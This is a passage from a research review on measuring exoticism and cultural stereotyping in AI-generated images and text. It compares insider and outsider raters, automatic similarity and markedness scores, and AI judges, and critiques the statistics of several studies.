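*TALES* had only insider readers, and the writing experiment had no independent readers. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) compared raters inside and outside a region, but on pairs of words. They showed three language models a couple of known stereotypes, such as "French, intelligent", and had them continue the list. From tens of thousands of results, they chose about 1,000 for each of eight world regions, favouring traits that the models linked with one country more than with others. Three raters in the region then said whether each pair was a stereotype, and three raters outside it did the same for the most distinctive pairs.

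| Nationality and trait | Raters in the region who called it a stereotype | Raters outside who did |
|---|---|---|
| Nepalese, mountaineers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Sri Lankan, good at cricket | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Thai, curry | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Indian, smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nigerian, scammers | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Italian, gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japanese, greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
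| Iranian, cruel | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the top three rows, people abroad knew a pleasant cliché that people in the region did not. This may not show exoticism, because the raters outside the region were members of its diaspora who lived in North America. An Indian in Ohio may know that Americans say Indians smell bad because someone has said it to her. Her answer is useful evidence about what Americans say, but it does not reflect a fantasy of her own about India. *SeeGULL* has no ratings of Indian stereotypes from Americans without ties to South Asia.

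The raters in the region were often not insiders either. None lived in Nepal or Iran, and the only ones in sub-Saharan Africa lived in Kenya, so it was Kenyans who confirmed that Nigerians have a reputation as scammers. The two people who knew the stereotype that the Japanese are greedy lived in China, Indonesia or Vietnam, and may have been reporting how people there see the Japanese. The ratings of "Iranian, cruel" likewise don't show how Iranians see themselves.

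Jha and colleagues asked raters whether they were aware of a common opinion, and stressed that they were not asking whether the raters agreed with it. The answer "Not a stereotype" also covered pairs that raters considered factual, so a rater in India who chose it for Sri Lankans and cricket may have considered it a fact that Sri Lankans are good at cricket. The ratings also do not measure offence. Separate raters scored how offensive each trait would be as a generalisation about a group, and gave "mountaineers" and "curry" the lowest possible score.

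Three raters per side is also very few. If exactly half the people in both groups know a certain stereotype, the chance that at least two of three raters know it is 50% in each group. In a quarter of cases, a majority of the outsiders and a minority of the insiders would then recognise the stereotype, although the groups do not differ. All three outsiders and none of the insiders would recognise it in about 16 of every thousand cases. The individual examples therefore illustrate what a difference might look like but do not establish that one exists.

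*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages. Three raters from a particular country judged each one in their own language. Many of the stereotypes are about foreigners, so the study is relevant to choosing outsiders as raters. All three raters in Mexico recognised "indigenous" as a stereotype of Guatemalans, but none of the three in Spain did. Of 1,138 pairs of a group and an attribute judged in both Portugal and Brazil, at least two of the three raters called 45.4% stereotypes in Portugal and 74.6% in Brazil. Brazilians may know more stereotypes or apply the word more freely. Either way, a researcher who recruited "Portuguese-speaking outsiders" would get different results depending on where the raters lived.

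Even ideal raters could not find exoticism in a pair of words, because a pair is too short to overdo a cultural detail. "Thai, curry" is a stereotype. An example of exoticism would be a story in which a Thai family eats curry at every meal and discusses the spices each time.

### Who flags hateful and stereotyping conversations

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used whole conversations in which testers had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group and other people then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule against such content.

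In *STAR*, members of the targeted group flagged a definite or probable problem in 45% of cases. For other people, the paper's text gives 30% but its table gives 39%. The 30% is probably a mistake, because the table lists their rates for hate speech and stereotypes as 41% each. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it came mainly from hate speech, which members flagged in 50% of cases and others in 41%. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.37). If the groups judged alike, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

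The result gives little support to the idea that insiders are much more alert to stereotypes in text. However, the researchers also read a sample of the raters' explanations and found that members more often objected to "positive" stereotypes and to indirect references to their group. If this holds for national cultures, insiders should object to flattering exotic prose more often than outsiders do. This finding is only an impression from a sample. Also, most conversations had raters from just one of the two groups, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the conversations.

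### The missing comparison

The image studies are a reasonable guide to what insiders will dislike in text. The school lehenga and the sombrero in the kitchen draw the same complaint, mixed in both cases with complaints about plain errors. There is less reason to expect the same gap between insider and outsider ratings. Outsiders can see that a desk in an image is melting, but those who have never heard of a mundavalya cannot tell that a story has put it on the wrong person. This ignorance could make the gap larger in text than in images. However, a single story can mention jasmine often enough for raters to notice the excess without reading many stories.

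None of these studies gave the same passages about daily life to residents and to foreigners with no ties to the place. Such a comparison would need a text equivalent of the real photographs in the image studies. Stories by local authors are the obvious choice, but raters might recognise which stories a model wrote, or prefer the human ones for their originality and surprise. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* reports that human stories score higher than generated ones on both qualities.

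Editing the stories would avoid much of this problem. A researcher could ask a local teacher to correct the errors in a generated story about a school day in Rajasthan. The teacher would then write a second version, changing only the lehengas to school uniforms and the feast to an ordinary lunch. Residents and foreigners would each read one version, chosen at random, and say how typical it was of a school day there, whether anything was overdone and how much they would like to read more. If residents found the uniforms more typical and foreigners found the lehengas more typical, errors could not explain the difference, because the teacher had removed them. Telling half of the foreigners beforehand that pupils wear uniforms would show whether any preference for the lehengas came only from not knowing this.

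## Measuring exoticism without cultural raters

One sign of exoticism is repetition, which a computer can measure without human raters. If a model draws Mexicans in sombreros whether they are cooking or playing soccer, the pictures will be more alike than pictures of such different activities should be. If a system mentions the Alps in nearly every prompt about Switzerland, a program can count the mentions.

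### The same person in every activity

In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues looked for this kind of persistence. They chose 13 countries of the Global South (Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Libya, Mexico, Papua New Guinea, Sudan, Tunisia and Venezuela) and three of the Global North (the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia). For each country, they prompted Stable Diffusion to show a person doing everyday activities such as cooking, buying groceries, taking a flight or playing golf. They report generating 25 images per prompt, but an appendix describes 480 prompts run only twice each, so the sample size is uncertain.

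Ghosh and colleagues also generated baseline pictures from prompts that named a country but no activity, such as "person from Mexico", and used CLIP to calculate how similar each activity picture was to its country's baseline. An activity should change the picture, because a hiker needs boots and a golfer needs a club. If a picture of a Mexican hiker still closely resembles the Mexican baseline, they attribute the similarity mainly to unchanged clothing.

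The average similarity was 0.74 for the southern countries and 0.40 for the northern ones. Papua New Guinea had the highest average, 0.88. People from there appeared shirtless, with face paint and ornaments, even on a plane. The lowest southern average was Colombia's 0.63, still well above the 0.42 of the United Kingdom and Australia. The scores for single activities varied more:

| Country | At home | On a flight | Cooking | At work |
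|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Australia | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Colombia | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mexico | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Mexico's score falls from 0.87 at home to 0.59 on a flight. The flight pictures may show fewer sombreros, but the background may also have affected the score. An aircraft cabin looks unlike most other places, while pictures of a Mexican at home and of a Mexican doing nothing in particular might both show the same sort of house.

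CLIP compares whole pictures, so faces, skin, lighting and camera angle can all affect the score. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of two pictures that differed only in background and still scored 0.91. This suggests that backgrounds matter little, but it is a single pair. They give no example of two pictures with the same background and different clothes, which would show how much the clothes matter. A researcher could check by removing the backgrounds and comparing only the people.

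CLIP might also distinguish some clothes better than others. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it adds no further bias, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too. But the two could share a bias. If CLIP learned to distinguish a chef's hat from a golf cap but not one Sudanese robe from another, Sudan would score high even if the robes varied. They describe checking for the opposite error, a low score for similar clothes in different colours, and found no cases of it.

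### Sameness and falsity

Even a perfect measure of sameness would not show whether a picture is wrong. A Thai monk wears a robe to eat, travel and study, so accurate pictures of him would score high. A model could also score low and still produce exotic pictures. Suppose it showed Mexicans in a sombrero in the kitchen, a mariachi suit at the office and an Aztec headdress on the plane. The pictures would score low because they differ from one another, but a Mexican would probably object to all of them.

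Requesting something that should replace the costume is more revealing. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for Americans wearing caps, the model produced baseball caps, but it still showed Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear. A request for Indian surgeons produced a Hindu surgeon in a scrub cap and a Muslim surgeon in a religious skullcap. These examples show directly that the costume persists, and they are stronger evidence of error because the picture contradicts the prompt or the needs of the job. However, they are selected examples, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often the model made such mistakes.

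All four authors grew up in India, so they looked at most of the other countries' pictures as outsiders. This hardly matters for some pictures. They found Egyptians on flights wearing the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, and an outsider can see that this is wrong. The pictures of Sudan are harder to judge. The model kept drawing white robes and turbans, which the authors acknowledge are common there because of the heat and for religious reasons. They add that people in Sudan also wear other things, which is surely true, but whether the model overdid the robes depends on how many people wear them at work or at the shops. Someone from Khartoum could give a rough estimate, which we can't get from Sudan's similarity score of 0.81.

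*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* avoids some of these problems by recording what people in the pictures wear. It covers 206 nationalities and five activities, with one picture of each combination from DALL-E 3 and one from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed somebody in traditional dress, and the share was highest for the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. The label covered anything that looked traditional, including clothes from a neighbouring country, so it measures how often the models produce traditional dress but not whether the dress matches the nationality.

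For soccer and jogging, a separate label marked clothes as impractical. Outsiders can apply it fairly reliably, because a long robe is awkward to run in anywhere. But the label also covers business suits, which don't indicate exoticism, and it doesn't help with depictions of people drinking coffee, because they can do that comfortably in almost any clothes.

### Words that set a group apart

Language models show a similar pattern in their word choices. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) collected 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The descriptions covered five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. For each group, the study identified words that appeared significantly more often than in descriptions of a default group, which was white people for race and men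 for gender. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if it stood out against both defaults.

The method borrows the linguistic idea of markedness. English adds an "s" to mark a plural and leaves the singular unmarked. Similarly, people often mention someone's race only when the person isn't white. The words that distinguished white people were mostly plain descriptions, such as "blue", "fair" and "freckles". Those for Middle Eastern people included "headscarf", "flowing", "religious" and "traditional", and those for Latina women included "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm". One GPT-4 description called a Middle Eastern person's eyeliner "a nod to ancient Egyptian royalty".

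A standard scoring program rated none of the top words as negative, so a filter for insults would have missed them, although many resemble the flattering language of exoticism. A fixed list of stereotypes also worked badly. It included "tall" and "athletic" as stereotypes of Black people, but GPT-3.5 used such words so often for white characters that those characters appeared to fit the stereotypes better than its Black characters did. Comparing the words actually used for each group avoids having to guess the clichés in advance.

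The researchers still have to choose the default group in advance, and Cheng and colleagues relied on American stereotypes to interpret the words. Their prompts also asked directly about ethnicity. A person told to describe herself as an Asian woman might reasonably mention her heritage, but it would be odd for her to mention it when describing her morning commute.

Their human comparison came from an earlier experiment, in which Black and white Americans described themselves and then imagined themselves as members of the other group. The descriptions of imagined Black selves contained the most stereotypes. This method compares insiders with outsiders without ratings, because both groups write descriptions and a program compares the words. A researcher could ask Mexicans and foreigners to describe an ordinary Mexican kitchen and test which group's descriptions are closer to a model's. A closer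 match with the foreigners would be better evidence of an outsider's view than a list of distinctive words alone.

### How rewriting marks and flattens a country

Urman and colleagues applied the idea of markedness to the hidden rewriting of image prompts. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room" and "a lawyer", and combined each with 31 pairings of a language and a country or territory, such as Spanish with Mexico. With the originals, which named no country, this made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They submitted them all to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, and collected the rewritten versions.

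Some additions were irrelevant to the prompt. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriting placed the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. For an Arabic prompt asking for a person doing sports in Egypt, it described a runner by the Nile in light sportswear, with the pyramids in the background. The clothing suits the activity, so a test that checked only for costumes would miss the clichéd setting.

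The first of the researchers' two measures, the Contextual Markedness Score (CMS), is the distance between the rewritten prompt with no country and the rewritten prompt for a named one:

CMS = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

Here e₀ and e₁ are the embeddings of the first and second texts, and cos is their cosine similarity. A country's CMS is the average over its prompts.

The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom with 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African countries scored nearly as high. Prompts with no country therefore produced images fairly close to those for the United States.

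Language may explain part of this, since the prompts that named no country were in English, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom. But it cannot explain everything, because Germany, with German prompts, scored lower than Australia and India did with English ones. Seo, Choi and colleagues, in *Exposing Blindspots*, also found an American default in pictures from five openly available models. They compared pictures for six countries with each other and with pictures from prompts that named no country, and the closest match was between the United States and no country.

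A high CMS isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score (CFS), tests whether the differences come from a few words that the system uses everywhere. It averages two fractions:

- Prevalence is the share of the different words added for a country that are distinctive of it.
- Spread is the share of prompts to which the rewriting added at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words.

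A word counts as distinctive if the system adds it often for one country and seldom for others. In symbols:

Prevalence = |{t ∈ V : w(t) > τ}| ÷ |V|

Spread = |{p ∈ P : T ∩ I(p) ≠ ∅}| ÷ |P|

CFS = (Prevalence + Spread) ÷ 2

V is the set of different words added for the country, and w(t) is how distinctive the word t is. The cutoff τ keeps the top quarter of scores within each system. P is the set of prompts, T the ten most distinctive words, and I(p) the words added to prompt p.

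Suppose a system adds 20 different words to ten prompts about Switzerland. Four of the words, such as "alpine" and "chalet", are distinctive, and nine of the prompts contain at least one of them. Prevalence is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, and spread is 0.9, so the CFS is their average, 0.55. For another country, eight of the 20 words are distinctive, but they appear in only three prompts, where they fit the subject. Its CFS is (0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 0.35. The second score is lower, despite the larger local vocabulary, because the system uses those words more selectively.

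The real results for Switzerland were much like the invented ones. Its CFS was above 0.48 in all three systems, whether the prompts were in German, French or Italian. Swedish prompts about Finland had the highest score, 0.55. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

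The countries with the narrowest vocabulary were rich and European, although exoticism is usually thought of as something that happens to non-Western cultures. One reason may be that snow is easier to put in any outdoor scene than a sphinx is. The measure also gives little weight to clichés that many countries share, such as the word "traditional", which could exoticise dozens of countries without being distinctive of any. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* found that DALL-E 3 often added this word when it rewrote prompts. The word appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others.

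### Where the clichés enter

An image model might add clichés even without a rewritten prompt, so finding the same words in rewritten prompts and in pictures doesn't prove that the rewriting caused the clichés. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts for four countries, along with versions rewritten by GPT-Image, to two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. All the prompts were in English. A vision-language model then described each image in words, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

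With rewritten prompts, the share of British pictures whose descriptions mentioned a Union Jack rose from about 12% to 40% for Flux and from 2% to 18% for SDXL. The share of Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14% for Flux. Each image model received both versions of each prompt under the same settings, so the rewriting must have caused the average differences.

The distance from the no-country pictures also increased significantly for all four countries with Flux, and for all but India with SDXL. This is weaker evidence of exoticism than the flags, because any added detail can move a picture away from the baseline. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. Some individual scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions, so the researchers apparently added prevalence and spread here without halving the sum. This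 doesn't affect the percentage increases, but the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for text.

A smaller experiment on Switzerland separated the effect of language from that of rewriting by comparing pictures from translated prompts, from English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and from rewritten versions of the English prompts. Translation mostly changed things with no cultural meaning, such as billboards. The rewriting added lederhosen and fondue. "Lederhosen" was also among the ten most distinctive words that Imagen's rewriting added for Switzerland in French and Italian. Imagen and Gemini are different Google products, but the same kind of rewriting could explain how Bavarian clothes got into the Gemini pictures that a German-speaking Swiss rater marked down.

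An image model can also produce such details without prompt rewriting. The version of Stable Diffusion that Ghosh and colleagues used has no rewriting step, and it still drew the sombreros. India was a mixed case in Urman and colleagues' experiment too. With Flux, 8% of the descriptions of Indian pictures mentioned a kurta, a long loose shirt, with the original prompt and 17% with the rewritten one. In the three commercial systems, between a third and a half of the words most distinctive of a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive in its rewritten prompts. The rest could have come from the image model or from the model that described the pictures.

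A developer who removes "sombrero" from rewritten prompts may therefore still get sombreros, though probably fewer. A researcher who tests only the image model may underestimate the exoticism that users of the full product see. The size of the effect will vary with the model that rewrites the prompts. For GPT-Image, the researchers could choose that model, and they chose a small one, GPT-5.4 nano.

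### Counting flags and lanterns

*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* counted symbols in 396 AI-generated images, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 subjects (such as women, cities and festivals) and three image models. Four vision-language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL) counted political symbols, such as flags and parliaments, and cultural ones, such as temples and traditional clothes, and rated how modern each image looked. Two human experts checked 67 of the images, mostly ones on which these models had disagreed, and agreement between the experts and the models was good, with an alpha of 0.82.

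Pictures of the Eastern countries, a group that in this study included Brazil and Russia, averaged 4.02 cultural symbols each, compared with 2.87 for the Western countries. The averages were about one and a half standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.56), and by convention a d of 0.8 is already large. Flags were more prominent in the Western pictures (d = 1.33). But France and Germany had more cultural symbols than South Korea and hardly any more flags, while the United States and the United Kingdom had by far the most flags, so the division was not really between East and West. The researchers conclude that the models favour the core English-speaking countries over everyone else.

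The counts are easier to interpret than the study's index of "cultural exoticization", which gives 40% of the weight to cultural symbols, 30% to looking traditional and 30% to the absence of a flag. Consider a picture of an ordinary modern office in Seoul, with no flag and no cultural symbols:

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

The office scores 0.3 for exoticization although it contains nothing exotic. Hanging an enormous flag in it would reduce the score to 0. This scoring may make sense as a measure of which countries look like political powers, but a Korean office worker would be unlikely to find the office with the flag more typical.

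Some of the statistics are also doubtful. The reported p-value for the East–West difference on this index is 0.018, but the accompanying test result corresponds to about 0.07. The festival analysis has 144 observations, although the design yields only 36 festival pictures. Each picture was apparently counted four times, once for each AI coder, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The text gives 3.90 cultural symbols for Eastern women and 2.43 for Western women, but a table gives 3.67 and 2.54, and the difference between the two groups in the table falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

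The counts also do not test persistence, because the prompts named no activities and a picture of a festival in Japan ought to contain lanterns. The coders counted every lantern and every person in traditional dress separately, so a crowded festival would score far higher than a single dancer in the same costume.

### When a repeated feature is excessive

Several of these results match what insiders have said. "Papel picado", the cut-paper bunting of Mexican celebrations, was among the ten most distinctive additions for Mexico in all three systems that Urman and colleagues tested, and Mexican evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study complained about colourful party decorations. Indian focus groups objected to the constant sarees, and "saree" or "sari" appears on every system's list for India. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture, and Switzerland is near the top for flattening.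 This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the studies used different prompts and partly different models.

Other complaints do not show up in these measures. Participants in an Indian focus group thought a market was too colourful, but counting objects does not measure their brightness. Many East Asian participants in Lan and colleagues' study objected that the faces looked Western, yet most of these measures would score such a picture favourably because it is closer to the default. A low CMS can therefore mean either that a system avoids clichés about a country or that it has replaced local life with American life.

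The measures also flag features that may be realistic. In the experiment with Flux, rewriting the prompts significantly increased rain in the British pictures, from 0% of descriptions to 9%, which is probably not excessive for Britain. "Thobe", the long robe worn by Saudi men, was among the most distinctive additions for Saudi Arabia in all three systems. Many Saudi men wear one to the office, so its frequent appearance might be accurate, whereas even one pharaoh's headcloth in a Cairo office would be absurd.

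Judging whether a feature is excessive requires knowing how common it is in real life among the people and on the occasion depicted. Photographs taken by residents can provide some of this information, but few show ordinary offices and kitchens. Insiders can fill the gap, and they can also tell when a common detail looks wrong in its setting, such as a wedding sari at a bus stop.

Automatic scores can move in the opposite direction from insiders' judgements. Seo and colleagues asked image-editing models to make pictures more representative of a country, five times in a row. CLIP's score for how well the pictures matched their prompts stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings by people from the depicted countries fell sharply. A developer who watched only the CLIP score would have seen no reason to stop editing. The human ratings averaged cultural representation with image quality, so some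 of the fall may reflect blurred or damaged pictures.

The two approaches could be combined. A program can go through thousands of outputs and produce a short list of items for each country, such as papel picado for Mexico or kurtas for India, with the share of office, kitchen and street scenes in which each item appears. Insiders would then estimate how often they see each item in those places, before learning the model's figure. If Mexican office workers said that papel picado hangs in one office in fifty and the model put it in one in three, a few hundred photographs of offices could help show which figure is closer.

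## Handing insiders' judgements to other raters and AI judges

A developer may generate thousands of test pictures for each new version of a model, far more than a panel of insiders can rate. It would help if insiders could write down their knowledge once, so that hired raters or an AI judge could apply it to every later picture.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* tested this idea with 27 participants and six objects. Blind and low-vision people living in the UK discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. People who had lived in Kerala for several years discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. People who had lived in Tamil Nadu discussed Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum used in South Indian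 classical music.

The blind participants judged the pictures from spoken descriptions, usually with the help of a sighted friend or relative. They imagined holding the cane or reading the braille by touch. At least some of what insiders know about an object can therefore be put into words.

### Nine criteria for a drum

Five people joined the two-hour online workshop on the Mridangam. The facilitator, a researcher from Tamil Nadu, showed them 16 generated pictures and asked them to imagine a company choosing images for a tourism advertisement. Each participant said whether each picture could be shown, needed improvement or could not be shown, and then the group discussed it.

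The researchers separated the visual features that people mentioned from the reasons they gave. They dropped features that participants disagreed about or considered minor, and turned the rest into yes/no criteria:

- The drum does not look like another instrument, such as a tabla.
- It is long and barrel-shaped, and tapers towards both ends, one slightly larger than the other.
- The body is jackwood.
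- The body has no intricate design or detailed patterns.
- The heads are goat, cow or buffalo skin.
- Each head has a raised black disc in the middle.
- The disc on the smaller head is slightly smaller.
- Leather straps run along the body from one head to the other.
- The drum lies on its side.

A picture counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets all nine criteria. Some of the criteria have practical reasons. For example, players tune the drum with the straps. The fourth criterion is the closest to exoticism because it concerns too much ornament.

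As a first check, the researchers applied the criteria to the 16 workshop pictures and compared the results with the participants' majority opinion. The two matched for 88% of the pictures. However, the participants had approved only two pictures and all 16 failed the criteria, so criteria that no picture could pass would have matched just as often. The researchers had also written the criteria from the same opinions they used to check them.

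The facilitator then applied the criteria to 50 new pictures of drums, ten from each of five image models. Only five passed, all from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. That model's other five failed mainly because of decorative patterns. Including photographs of real drums would have shown whether the criteria reject those too.

### How well others applied the criteria

The AI judge, a 2024 model called GPT-4o, agreed with the facilitators on 78% to 88% of the pictures across the six objects. It accepted too many pictures of every object except Pallanguzhi. The researchers also asked colleagues who had not met the participants to apply the criteria.

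These percentages look less impressive next to a simple alternative. Most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would often have agreed with the facilitator too:

| Object | Rejecting everything | GPT-4o | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 92% | 82% | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi | 82% | 78% | 92% |
| Mridangam | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Kasavu saree | 88% | 88% | 94% |
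| Chundan Vallam | 100% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture would have. Its overall verdicts also hide mistakes, because it can correctly reject a picture that fails several criteria after detecting only one of the failures. The facilitator found excessive patterns on 33 of the 50 Mridangams, but GPT-4o detected them on only 18% of those.

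Four of the objects had a criterion about ornament, and GPT-4o's mistakes varied widely:

| Criterion | Decorated pictures that GPT-4o flagged | Plain pictures that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mridangam: no intricate patterns on the body | 18% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam: plain bow | 83% | 31% |
| Kasavu saree: no heavy embellishments | 67% | 82% |
| Guide cane: no decorative stripes | 84% | 85% |

With the boat, GPT-4o flagged most of the decorated bows but also most of the plain ones. A judge that simply shared outsiders' taste for ornament would probably not have produced this pattern. GPT-4o seems to have had trouble judging how much ornament was too much for a particular object, which is the main thing a test for exoticism has to measure.

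The colleagues' mistakes are easier to explain. One criterion required a guide cane to have "sections that are a white color", and a colleague took this to mean at least two sections. Better wording would fix that. Other criteria depended on what participants had said in the workshops. The facilitator of the cane workshops had a fairly concrete idea of which patterns were "too decorative", but the colleague had to guess.

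The criterion against "heavy embellishments" on the saree caused similar trouble. Participants had accepted decoration woven into the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The colleague, who did not know this, took the criterion to forbid all embellishment. The two raters agreed on this criterion for just 58% of the pictures, although they agreed on the final verdict for 94%. A row of sarees from plain to overdone, with a mark where participants began to object, would probably have conveyed the limit better than the word "heavy".

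All the criteria also describe an object on its own. An accurately drawn mridangam would meet them even if the image model put one in every picture of a waiting room in Chennai. To detect exoticism, insiders would also have to write criteria for when an object belongs in a picture, and someone would have to apply them to sets of pictures.

### Criteria that insiders disagree about

Participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop pictures, and on 63% of those showing Pallanguzhi. The researchers left out contested features, such as red tape on a guide cane, and so got lists that most participants could accept. They acknowledge that this may favour the dominant view in a community.

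Leaving out contested features is a bigger problem when the subject is exoticism, because insiders are often divided about exotic images. Suppose a Mexican panel is evenly split over sombreros in the kitchen. The researcher drops the criterion, and the AI judge then passes every cook in a sombrero. Anyone who sees only the scores will think that Mexicans approve. Dropping contested criteria would also have hidden the Pakistani workshop's argument about women in traditional clothes. Advocates of thick evaluation make a similar objection to scores.

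Researchers could instead keep the contested criterion and record how many panel members supported it. They would then report, for example, that a picture fails by the standards of half the panel.

### When a language model writes the criteria

The researchers also had GPT-4o write its own criteria for each object. Its criteria for the guide cane ruled out "extraneous decorations", but those for Pallanguzhi required traditional motifs on or around the board. For the Chundan Vallam, it required "distinct decorative elements", such as colourful flags or cloth, while participants wanted a boat with a plain bow. For the Mridangam, it allowed "minimal decorative carvings" and left out the black discs, while participants wanted a plain drum.

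GPT-4o's lists are the best evidence in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that a model may associate Indian objects with ornate decoration, although it wrote only one list per object and most people would expect a guide cane to be plainer than a festival boat. DALL-E 3 also added such decoration when it expanded a simple request for a Chundan Vallam into a description that included "intricate carvings". The researchers used such rewritten prompts for several of the image models, so some of the decoration that the participants' criteria penalised was in the prompt.

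A developer who let the same model write the criteria and apply them might end up rewarding image models for adding ornament.

### Scoring exaggeration from 1 to 5

Malakouti and colleagues had AI judges score exaggeration directly. The instructions defined 1 as "appropriate and balanced", 3 as having several idealised or overemphasised features, and 5 as "strongly stereotypical, misleading, or culturally irrelevant". The definition of 5 mixes exaggeration with error. For example, plain Bavarian lederhosen in a picture of Switzerland could score 5 for being culturally irrelevant without being exaggerated.

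The researchers compared the scores of two AI judges, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, with those of human raters using a rank correlation, which depends only on how each rater ordered the pictures. The correlation was 0.25 for InternVL3 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-VL. It was also 0.34 between two human raters of the same nationality, so Qwen2.5-VL did about as well as a second insider.

That is a low benchmark. When human raters scored how faithfully a picture showed an activity in their country, their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with each other, and GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with theirs. Insiders evidently find it harder to agree on exaggeration than on faithfulness, and an AI judge cannot closely match a standard that insiders do not share. Using ten raters per picture instead of two would make the averages steadier and the test of the judge fairer.

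Raters found the most exaggeration in pictures of Iran (3.03) and the least in those of Nigeria (1.97), but France's score (2.63) was unexpectedly higher than Mexico's (2.41) and India's (2.38). Since people rated only their own country, the French may just have been stricter.

Malakouti and colleagues also developed an exaggeration score that doesn't need a judge to interpret a scale. A language model first lists clichés for a country and an activity, such as sombreros and paper bunting for a Mexican celebration. A second model scores how strongly each cliché appears in a generated picture and in real photographs. For each cliché, the program calculates:

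excess = max(0, score in the generated picture − average score in real photographs)

The picture's exaggeration score is its largest excess. Suppose the sombrero scores 0.7 in the generated picture and averages 0.3 in the photographs, while the bunting scores 0.4 in the picture and averages 0.5 in the photographs. The sombrero's excess is 0.4 and the bunting's is 0, so the picture's exaggeration score is 0.4.

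These scores correlated at 0.29 with the human ratings. The method can find only clichés that the language model produces, so it would probably miss something like the unexplained red clothes in the pictures of Northeast India. The choice of photographs is another weakness. The researchers kept the five of 20 web photographs per prompt with the highest CLIP scores, although they found that such scores tend to rise with exaggeration. If the photographs were more stereotyped than average, the subtraction would hide some of the exaggeration in the generated pictures.

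A weak AI judge can still be useful if it has less to decide. When the researchers asked InternVL3 how faithful a picture was, its answers correlated at only 0.20 with human ratings. They then had it list what was in the picture. A program compared the list with descriptions of what the scene should contain and combined the result with the exaggeration score. The correlation rose to 0.47. Two language models had written the descriptions, and insiders who checked a sample marked about 90% of them correct. Checking the descriptions takes much less work than writing them. But an item can be correct for a culture without suiting the scene, such as a kimono for a trip to the park in Japan.

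### Judges that rarely give low scores

Newer AI judges have a different problem in that they rarely give low ratings. Lee and colleagues had six of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate the 626 pictures that their American and Chinese participants had rated. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of the ratings were 1 or 2 out of 5. Even for the 213 pictures that the Americans rated 2 or lower, only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings were that low.

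If AI judges shared outsiders' expectations, one would expect their ratings to be closer to the outsiders'. The opposite happened:

| Pictures | Average difference from American raters | Average difference from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

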